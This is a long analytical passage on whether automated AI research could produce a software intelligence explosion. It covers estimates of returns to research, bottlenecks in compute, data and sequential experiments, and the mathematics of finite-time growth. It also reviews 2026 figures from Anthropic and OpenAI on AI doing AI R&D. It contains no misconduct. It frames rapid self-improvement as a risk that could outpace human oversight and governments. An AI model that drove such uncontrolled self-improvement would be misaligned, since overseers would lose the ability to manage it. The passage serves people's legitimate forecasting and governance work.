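All three cases start at today's pace, but the switch to an automated workforce might immediately raise it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats this initial speed-up as a separate quantity. Suppose, for illustration, that it is tenfold. Nine doublings in the fading case would then take less than 11 months, compared with more than three years if today's pace continued. So an r below 1 doesn't rule out several years of progress in less than a year. As Ho and Whitfill say in a note, r mainly affects what happens in the long run.

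### What is the value of r?

Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field every year, and measured results using existing estimates of how quickly software in each field had become more efficient. These estimates give only one average growth rate per field, too little to determine λ and β directly. Ho and Whitfill therefore began with a wide range of possible values and calculated which were most likely given the data.

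The central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the method is sound, is 1.069 to 3.212 for language models, 0.727 to 2.094 for computer vision and 0.380 to 2.708 for reinforcement learning. The estimates therefore favour acceleration, but the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning also include values well below 1, at which progress would slow down.

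The separate values of λ and β are even less certain than r. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill criticise earlier estimates for having a λ above 1 and explain that the data are too limited to determine each exponent. They hope the ratio of the two is more reliable.

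The 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. Halving both exponents, to 0.70 and 0.505, would leave r unchanged, but progress would then take 17 doublings, or about 32 months, to become ten times as fast. If r is above 1, progress would accelerate, but we can't tell from r alone how soon the acceleration would matter.

Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research. Language models use "residual connections", which let information skip some of a network's layers, and much of the inspiration for these came from computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out that contribution, but adding every computer vision paper would include a lot of work unrelated to language models.

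Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training grew about threefold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, roughly its share of research spending, r is about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the estimated growth in research effort and so raise r.

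Cunningham and colleagues arrive at almost the same value. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r exactly 1. But they also list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models to tenfold for AI software as a whole. If research effort triples, 2.5-fold growth gives an r of 0.83, which implies that progress would fade, while tenfold growth gives 2.1, which implies that it would accelerate rapidly.

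The 17-month example also depends on how fast efficiency grows. A doubling every 4.5 months is more than sixfold growth a year. If efficiency only triples each year, the first doubling takes about 7.6 months, and with the same λ and β the 17 months become 29.

When r is close to 1, progress is at first much the same whether r is above or below 1. Starting from today's pace, nine doublings take about 35 months if λ − β is 0.05 and about 47 months if it is −0.05. Governments would see rapid progress in both cases and would find it difficult to tell which they were in.

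### Why the estimates could be too high or too low

The most serious reason to think the estimates are too high is that AI companies were buying far more chips throughout the period. Some software improvements are valuable only when there is plenty of compute. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Some apparent software progress may therefore have depended on growth in compute. A software-driven intelligence explosion would happen without that growth, so r would be lower than the historical record suggests. The estimates also assume that automated researchers would have enough chips for their experiments, and Ho and Whitfill calculate that a shortage could cut r to a third of its value.

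The estimates may also be too low. Most count only improvements to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out later training and the tools that developers build around a model, which have been important sources of progress. Making AI researchers more capable could also increase effective research labour by more than the equation assumes.

Ho and Whitfill add that this last argument could also imply a lower r. If progress depends on better researchers, A should measure intelligence rather than efficiency, and intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly.

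A deeper problem is that economists developed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An automated workforce might grow a hundredfold in a year or two. Taken literally, the equation implies that an infinite number of researchers would produce infinite progress at once, but some discoveries have to come after others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits how much extra researchers can contribute at any moment. His version is more realistic but harder to estimate. Ho and Whitfill conclude that further statistical analysis of the same data would add little, and that researchers should run controlled experiments instead.

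An r above 1 therefore seems plausible, and for language models it seems somewhat more likely than not if no other shortage limits progress. But the evidence is too weak to support either Good's "unquestionably" or a confident prediction that progress would fade.

### Why r must eventually fall below 1

Even if r is well above 1 when automation begins, it can't stay there forever, because physics and mathematics limit how efficient software can be. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates returns to research that get worse as software approaches those limits. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but say it is uncertain how much progress would come first.

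Some parts of the process will reach their limits much earlier than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a program that already uses its chips at 50% of the highest possible efficiency. AI could at most double that efficiency, however many researchers worked on it.

Progress can also stall because AI is good at improving only some of the software. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient but can't improve the other, training still needs 50.5% of the original compute. Overall efficiency has less than doubled, and further work on the improved process would achieve almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect this uneven progress to produce "growth spurts", in which AI research accelerates and then slows until AI learns to improve the remaining parts.

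How much a spurt matters depends on how far it gets. The nine doublings in the accelerating case multiply software efficiency by 512, about one doubling short of the thousandfold jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If returns then worsened, progress would slow, but from a very high speed. With λ − β at −0.3 from then on, another nine doublings would take about a year. The total would be nearly two GPT-3-to-GPT-4 jumps in less than two and a half years, without any new chips. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that r would stay above 1 long enough to produce machines many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But that much progress so quickly might already be more than governments could cope with.

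## Could computing power, data or time hold it back?

The growth equation has only two inputs, the software itself and research labour. Real research also needs chips for experiments, data for models to learn from, and time to train each new model. Any of these could become a bottleneck that limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become.

Suppose AI makes 95 days' worth of a 100-day project instant but can't speed up the remaining five. The project then goes 20 times as fast, and a smarter AI or a larger number of copies would make no further difference. If AI can do only 80% of the work, the limit is a factor of five. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

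1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. With f at 95%, a hundredfold speed-up of the automated work makes the project about 17 times as fast. A millionfold speed-up only raises that to 20.

This is a strong argument against infinite growth, but a much weaker one against an intelligence explosion, if that means years of progress in months. A project that goes 20 times as fast does 20 years of work in one. More than a third of the work would have to stay as slow as it is now to keep the speed-up below three times. The arithmetic also depends on two assumptions, that the slow share never shrinks and that nothing can make up for it. Most of the debate about bottlenecks is about these assumptions.

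### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues list the compute for these experiments as one possible bottleneck, alongside human labour and the compute for training and running models. A company that runs more automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips has fewer chips left for their experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers and experiments are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as gas can replace electricity for heating. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, below 1 they are complements, and at 0 a company needs them in fixed proportions.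 A standard formula for research effort, with equal weight on compute (C) and researchers (L), is

effort = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table shows what happens to effort if compute stays fixed and only the number of researchers grows.

| σ | 100 times the researchers | A million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times the effort | 250,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
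| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

So if σ is well below 1, an enormous automated workforce would achieve little without more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's version of the objection, which is that if the inputs are complements, a software-driven acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. How far it gets before then depends on how strongly the inputs complement each other. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of that strength for AI research, but noted that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy.

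Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data from 2014 to 2024 to compare how much research compute and labour OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used with the prices of compute and labour. If companies respond to cheaper compute by using far more of it per researcher, compute and labour are probably substitutes.

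They analysed the data in two ways and got opposite answers. In the baseline version, which uses total research compute, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so automated researchers could speed up progress without more chips. The alternative version accounts for the increasing compute needed to run experiments near the scale of the largest models. A company with ten times the chips may be able to run no more of these experiments than before. In this version σ is about 0, and extra researchers would contribute almost nothing without more compute.

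The answer therefore depends mostly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 tests, and its software becomes ten times as efficient. If a useful test means training a model of some fixed ability, the same chips can now run 1,000 tests. But if a useful test has to use 1% as much compute as the company's largest training run, the company can still run only 100, although each one produces a better model. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible in the second case, because better algorithms help experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

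Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Josephson's guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a central point of disagreement. Small tests can understate an improvement's value. The transformer's advantage, for example, is much greater at large scale. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think further research might improve these predictions. Automated researchers might also favour methods that need less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments. If they found a faster way to do exactly the same calculation, for example, they would hardly need to train a model to know it worked.

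The estimates rest on little data. In a forum comment, Whitfill says that the best available figures for how spending is split between wages and compute come from a news report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. He also accepts that σ might change over time, in which case an explosion could begin while the inputs were substitutes and fizzle out once they became complements. That possibility is a serious problem for any forecast based on past data, because an automated workforce could soon be far larger, relative to its compute, than any workforce on record. Whitfill and Wu hope to settle the question with controlled experiments.

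If compute turns out to be the bottleneck, progress would continue as companies bought more chips, but much more slowly, because it would depend on how quickly factories could make them.

### Data and feedback

AI models have learned mostly from text on the internet and from examples that experts wrote for them. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write examples that show a system how to do something better than any person can.

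Developers have partly overcome both limits by training models on their own successful attempts at tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code. This training needs no human examples and can continue past human ability as long as the checks still work.

AI research suits this method fairly well, because an automated researcher can quickly measure whether a change has improved a small model. In biology, by contrast, an experiment may take weeks while cells grow, and the result may be unclear. So a shortage of data might hold back progress in other fields without stopping the software loop.

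But AI research also includes judgements that nobody can check quickly, such as which research programme will matter in two years, or whether a small improvement will still help at full scale. The only reliable way to test such an improvement may be a large training run. In such cases the data bottleneck is really a compute bottleneck, because good feedback is available but requires a great many chips.

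Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that much knowledge never gets into training data, because people can't put it into words or because it depends on a particular setting. He argues that even with unlimited compute, present methods might not produce a system that excels at tasks where no program can grade the answers. An explosion in the efficiency of AI software would therefore not guarantee an equal explosion in general ability.

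### Tasks that resist automation

In the arithmetic of the 100-day project, the slow share is fixed, but in practice AI keeps taking over more tasks. If the share that needs people falls from 5% to 2.5%, the maximum speedup rises from 20 times to 40 times. The limit therefore depends on how quickly that share shrinks, as well as how large it is.

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study this in a July 2026 paper on "feedback loops in innovation networks". They treat AI as one sector of an economy in which progress in one technology speeds up progress in others. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips give software researchers more compute. According to Chan and colleagues, the model can produce growth to infinity if automation of research advances fast enough in both software and hardware, even though some tasks still hold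 progress back. This refutes the claim that any task which resists automation must prevent an explosion. However, the result is theoretical, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to fill part of this gap. The growth equation assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done per unit of compute on those tasks.

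An explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less compute for the tasks it can already do, but people still have to do the rest, which holds back the whole project. Greater capability lets AI take on more of those tasks, but without efficiency gains, a fixed stock of compute has to cover them all, leaving less AI labour for each.

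In this model, the most that research can speed up with unlimited AI labour is

(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ)),

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0, this gives the familiar limits of 20 times at 95% and five times at 80%. But Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which allows plenty of work on some tasks to make up partly for a shortage on others. The limits are then about 2,200 times at 95% and 62 times at 80%. So the simple arithmetic, which looks like a law of nature, depends heavily on the assumption that nothing can compensate for the slow steps. The value of 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of automation in the economy, though, and nobody has measured it for AI research.

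Tadepalli uses the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, to estimate how quickly capability grows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks by timing skilled people on them. If the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks reflect how research work divides into short and long jobs, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more training compute.

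Each kind of progress then has its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1 for an explosion. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities:

- In 49%, both conditions held and an explosion followed.
- In 37%, efficiency alone was too slow.
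- In 7%, capability alone was too slow.
- In the remaining 7%, both were too slow.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is usually the weaker of the two is more robust, and held in 80% of simulations. It is also surprising, because the public debate is mostly about which tasks AI can't yet do. How quickly models become more efficient to run may matter more, but the estimates of efficiency growth that Tadepalli combines range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

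The estimate for capability is probably too optimistic. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, so they are not a random sample of AI researchers' work. And if some tasks need people for reasons other than length, such as a legal duty to sign something off, AI could not automate them however long its time horizon became. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model also leaves out compute for experiments, which is one of the most likely bottlenecks. But the model may understate the effect of AI that chose research directions better than any human. It would count such AI only as more efficient at that task, although its judgement might speed up the whole field.

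### Training runs and work in sequence

Some steps, such as training runs, take time however many researchers a company has. If each new generation needs a three-month run from scratch, there can be at most four generations a year, even if the research between runs is instant.

Companies can partly get around this. They can improve an existing model with further training and better tools, which takes much less time than building a new one. More efficient training also lets them reach a given level of ability sooner. Eth and Davidson think such workarounds may be enough to allow an explosion, while Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far they can go. A company with better training methods can either finish the same model in half the time, which shortens each round, or train for the full three months and get a stronger model, which increases the gain from each round.

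Other research has to happen in sequence because each experiment depends on the result of the last one. Trammell's July 2026 paper on "the bounded parallelizability of R&D" deals with this limit. A chain of 50 week-long experiments takes about a year, whether ten researchers work on it or ten million. They could save time by preparing for every possible result in advance, but if each experiment has two possible outcomes, looking ten steps ahead means exploring 1,024 branches. All those branches need chips, so the company would save time but run short of compute.

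Automated researchers could still make the chain much shorter by planning better experiments, writing code faster and working through the night. Human researchers spend much of their week on planning and coding rather than waiting for experiments to finish. But once AI has removed all the human delays, the pace depends on how long the experiments take to run.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

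Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, works out what such delays do to the mathematics. In the growth equation for automated research, any growth that is faster than exponential also reaches infinity on a definite date. It is tempting to conclude that the two always go together, but Ord shows that they don't. With A as the ability of the AI, his counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A.

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of log A, which rises as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential. To find the path that A follows, write B for log A. The growth rate of A is the same thing as the speed at which B increases, so dB/dt = B. B therefore grows exponentially, and A, which equals e^B, grows as the exponential of an exponential:

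A(t) = A₀^(e^t).

If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. A becomes extremely large but is finite at every moment.

There is a general test for which equations lead to infinity. If progress follows dA/dt = f(A), each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over all the gains from the starting level to infinity gives

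t* = ∫ dA/f(A).

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity at that time. For A log A the total is infinite, but raising the logarithm to even a slightly higher power, as in A(log A)^1.01, makes it finite. Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the community grew. He admits that only a narrow range of equations lies between exponential growth and growth to infinity in a finite time.

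It becomes much wider once he accounts for AI improving in rounds. A better training method speeds up research only after somebody has used it to build a better model and put that model to work, whereas the equations so far assume that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. Ord calls the time for one full round the generation time. He proves that ability can grow to infinity in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and ability keeps rising beyond every limit as the rounds continue.

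A small example shows how much more the first condition matters. Two companies each start with an AI whose ability is 2. At company X, every generation takes six months, and each new AI has the square of the previous one's ability. At company Y, each new AI is only one point better than the last, but the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

| Generation | X: months since start | X: ability | Y: months since start | Y: ability |
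|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 256 | 10.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 24 | 65,536 | 11.25 | 6 |
| 10 | 60 | about 10³⁰⁸ | 11.99 | 12 |

Company X makes enormous progress, but its ability stays finite because it completes only ten generations in five years and each one is finite. Company Y improves in tiny steps but completes infinitely many of them in its first year, and its ability passes every finite number before that year ends.

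The example also shows why doubling times can be misleading. At company X, ability doubles once in the first six months, twice in the next six and four times in the six after that. The average doubling time falls from six months to three to one and a half, the same pattern as in Yudkowsky's old sum. But that sum, which Ord traces to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, leads to infinity only because the rounds themselves get shorter, and do so quickly enough. If rounds took 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on, their lengths would fall towards zero, but their total would still grow without limit.

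No real company could do what company Y does. If its generation time can't fall below a month, it gains one point a month from the third generation on, so its growth is linear and its ability after two years is only 18. If each generation instead improved ability by a fixed percentage, ability would grow exponentially even with the same limit.

Ord thinks a limit of this kind is very likely. Some feedback loops take seconds, as when an AI rewrites its own instructions and tools. But these loops affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so they should run out of improvements quickly unless the underlying model also changes. Better training methods take months to have an effect, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

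He therefore expects any explosion to pass through several phases. Progress begins at the exponential pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times cannot fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. It finally levels off as ability approaches some limit.

This is a convincing case against growth to infinity, but Ord himself points out that AI research could still become dangerously fast with no change in the shape of the curve. If automation made research run at ten times its human speed, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

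It would also be hard to tell in advance which kind of growth was under way. Ord shows that some measure of AI ability could rise by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and still follow a curve that always stays finite. Many people would take such a rise as a sign of growth to infinity. Since no limited stretch of data can settle the question, he suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

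### Can delay stop the feedback?

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates the strength of the feedback from its speed. Burtsev measures strength with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how much harder that research has become, counting only gains that survive testing and make it into the next model. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if the number is above 1, and its effect dies away if the number is below 1.

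The delay between rounds has no influence on whether the number is above 1, but it does limit how quickly the gains can build up. However much research effort a company adds, the growth rate of an extra gain can't exceed

ln(R)/τ,

where R is the reproduction number and τ is the delay. In other words, the gain multiplies by at most R in each round. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, it can double every six months at best. Shortening the delay to one month would allow it to double every month.

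Burtsev also finds that a period of strong feedback can end by itself as the remaining improvements become harder to find, but it may still have a lasting effect. In one set of simulations without feedback, broadly capable AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With feedback that only briefly rises above the threshold, they arrive after about 13 and 25 years. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, and Burtsev chose the ability level that defines each milestone.

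In every simulation, each generation of AI takes six months to affect the next. Yet in the one with the strongest feedback, superintelligence follows broadly capable AI in less than five and a half months, because improvements made before AI became broadly capable are still taking effect and are enough to produce superintelligence. A long delay limits how often gains can feed back into development, but those gains can still be large. So even with a six-month delay, people can't count on having six months between a system they can manage and one they can't.

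## Has self-sustaining acceleration begun?

Most of the models so far rely on guesses about how much AI systems help the companies that build them, because outsiders could not see this. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on it, which are easy to misread. AI could do a large share of AI R&D without making progress much faster, for example if it writes all the code at a company that spends most of its time waiting for experiments. It could also triple the pace of progress, which might then stay at that level for a decade. Neither would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires progress to keep speeding up by itself.

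### How much of AI R&D does AI do?

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure covers only lines that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

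The share of code that an AI writes doesn't measure its share of the work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code also does things that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes saved the company that time only if someone would otherwise have done the work.

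In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which is meant to measure work rather than code. The index is the share of the company's AI R&D that Claude "leads" while people supervise at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so the index depends on how well Claude judges its own contribution.

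OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in the same month that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt still adds a full day to the total.

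The agents also need a lot of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

Anthropic describes a similar gap in Claude, which can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing what to aim for. In one of its regular tests, the company gives a model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The multiples depend on how slow the code was at the start, but Claude has clearly overtaken people at this kind of work.

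The evidence on judgement is weaker than it first looks. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the two choices. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues list the 64% among the best evidence for acceleration and don't mention the 20%.

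Whole research projects show a similar contrast. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would have after learning from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

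Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent test without such a score to aim at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), they gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering and produced two papers, but the original authors rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they fit the companies' own figures. Agents do very well when something can score their work, but much less well when they have to decide what is worth doing.

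Anthropic replies that progress in AI rarely depends on brilliant new ideas. Those arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. This is a good reply to the claim that automation can't matter until AI has great ideas, but it doesn't show how much faster AI development as a whole now goes.

### How much faster is progress?

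The simplest way to find out is to ask the staff. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the estimate is very likely too high, and cite an influential 2025 study in which AI made engineers less productive. In a METR survey of technical workers in early 2026, people put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

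Even so, companies have based important judgements on surveys like these. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 case that its models posed very little risk of automating research. Claude had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) considered the results little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the wording, and the difficulty of getting accurate estimates from people. It added that Anthropic's argument left out the important possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

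Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI has made research inside the company significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Individual people could still be gaining much more than this, because the steps that AI hasn't sped up limit overall progress. Anthropic says checking code has become a new bottleneck, because Claude writes it faster than people can review it. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but it also had far more compute by then. It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such figures.

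Another approach is to measure the models the companies release instead of their internal work. METR's time horizon was the best-known measure of this kind. According to figures Anthropic quotes, it rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but in March METR corrected its method and cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

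METR can measure a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, only if plenty of the test tasks are too hard for it. Mythos Preview completed so many of the longest tasks that METR could say only that its horizon was "at least" 16 hours. METR regards any measurement above that as unreliable with its current tasks. The measure therefore stopped working just as Claude was taking over much of Anthropic's research, so it can't show whether progress sped up as a result.

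According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 458*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a higher ceiling because it combines more than 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that the best score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Coding agents can't have caused that speedup, since Anthropic launched Claude Code only in February 2025. Since then, the best score has kept growing at a nearly constant rate, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

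By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, software efficiency triples every year, and each tripling adds about seven points to the index. If AI had doubled the pace of software progress for a full year, and compute had grown as usual, the index would have risen by about 22 points instead of 15. The actual rise was much closer to 15.

AI may have made a difference even though the line is straight. Ideas get harder to find, so the line might have started to flatten without AI. The ECI also lags behind changes in research, because the work behind a model released in September took place months earlier, when agents did less of it. But the ECI is evidence against the claim that AI had already made progress several times as fast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a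 large acceleration.

OpenAI's data can be read in more than one way. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on tasks its researchers gave them generally rose between January and July 2026, judging by tasks with a clear outcome. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. Agents could be succeeding more often at delegated tasks while making little progress on the hardest ones, which may determine how fast AI research advances.

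### Does the speed-up feed itself?

Cunningham and colleagues have devised a test for this that follows an improvement once around the loop. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the software again. The strength of the whole loop is a product of three terms:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software progress

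Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. Below that, each gain leads to a smaller one, and keeping the pace takes more people or chips.

The return to research is r, which Cunningham and colleagues take to be about 1. The last term, about 6.5, comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. The score rises by 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same amount.

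They have almost no evidence for the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The product reaches 1 when

1 × (research effort per point) × 6.5 = 1,

which gives 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each ECI point. To see why this is the break-even value, suppose software efficiency doubles. The score goes up by 4.5 points, and at about 15% a point, research effort also doubles. Since r is 1, twice the effort is just enough to produce the next doubling as quickly as the last. With a higher percentage the next doubling comes sooner, and with a lower one it takes longer.

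Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would meet the condition.

For a rough estimate of the real value, Cunningham and colleagues go back to February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff really had become four times as productive over those 16 points, as they estimated in the poll, each point would be worth

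4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%.

The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, well below the threshold of 1. To reach that threshold, research would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points.

The 9% is probably too high, because labour is only part of research effort. Much of the rest is compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6 times, or 3% per point.

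But the result also depends heavily on r, and estimates of r vary widely. The table shows the product for three values of r, under different assumptions about how much research productivity really rose over the 16 points. An r of 0.83 corresponds to one of the lower estimates of software progress, and 1.9 is the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

| r | Productivity doubled | Productivity quadrupled |
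|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.07 |

Only one combination reaches the threshold, and it requires both an optimistic value of r and a fourfold gain that nearly everyone considers exaggerated. If Anthropic is right that its research is less than twice as fast, the loop falls well short for all three values of r.

The better argument that acceleration may be close is that the middle term seems to be rising. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the later points may have raised productivity much more than the early ones. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four raised it by about 19%, which is above the threshold, although the average would still be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.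 They also point to OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. A company would hardly do that unless it found the models much more useful than before.

The same statement could also count against an explosion. Because one input has risen 100-fold, research effort may now be growing much faster than the threefold a year used in the calculation. If software progress has not sped up to match, r is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

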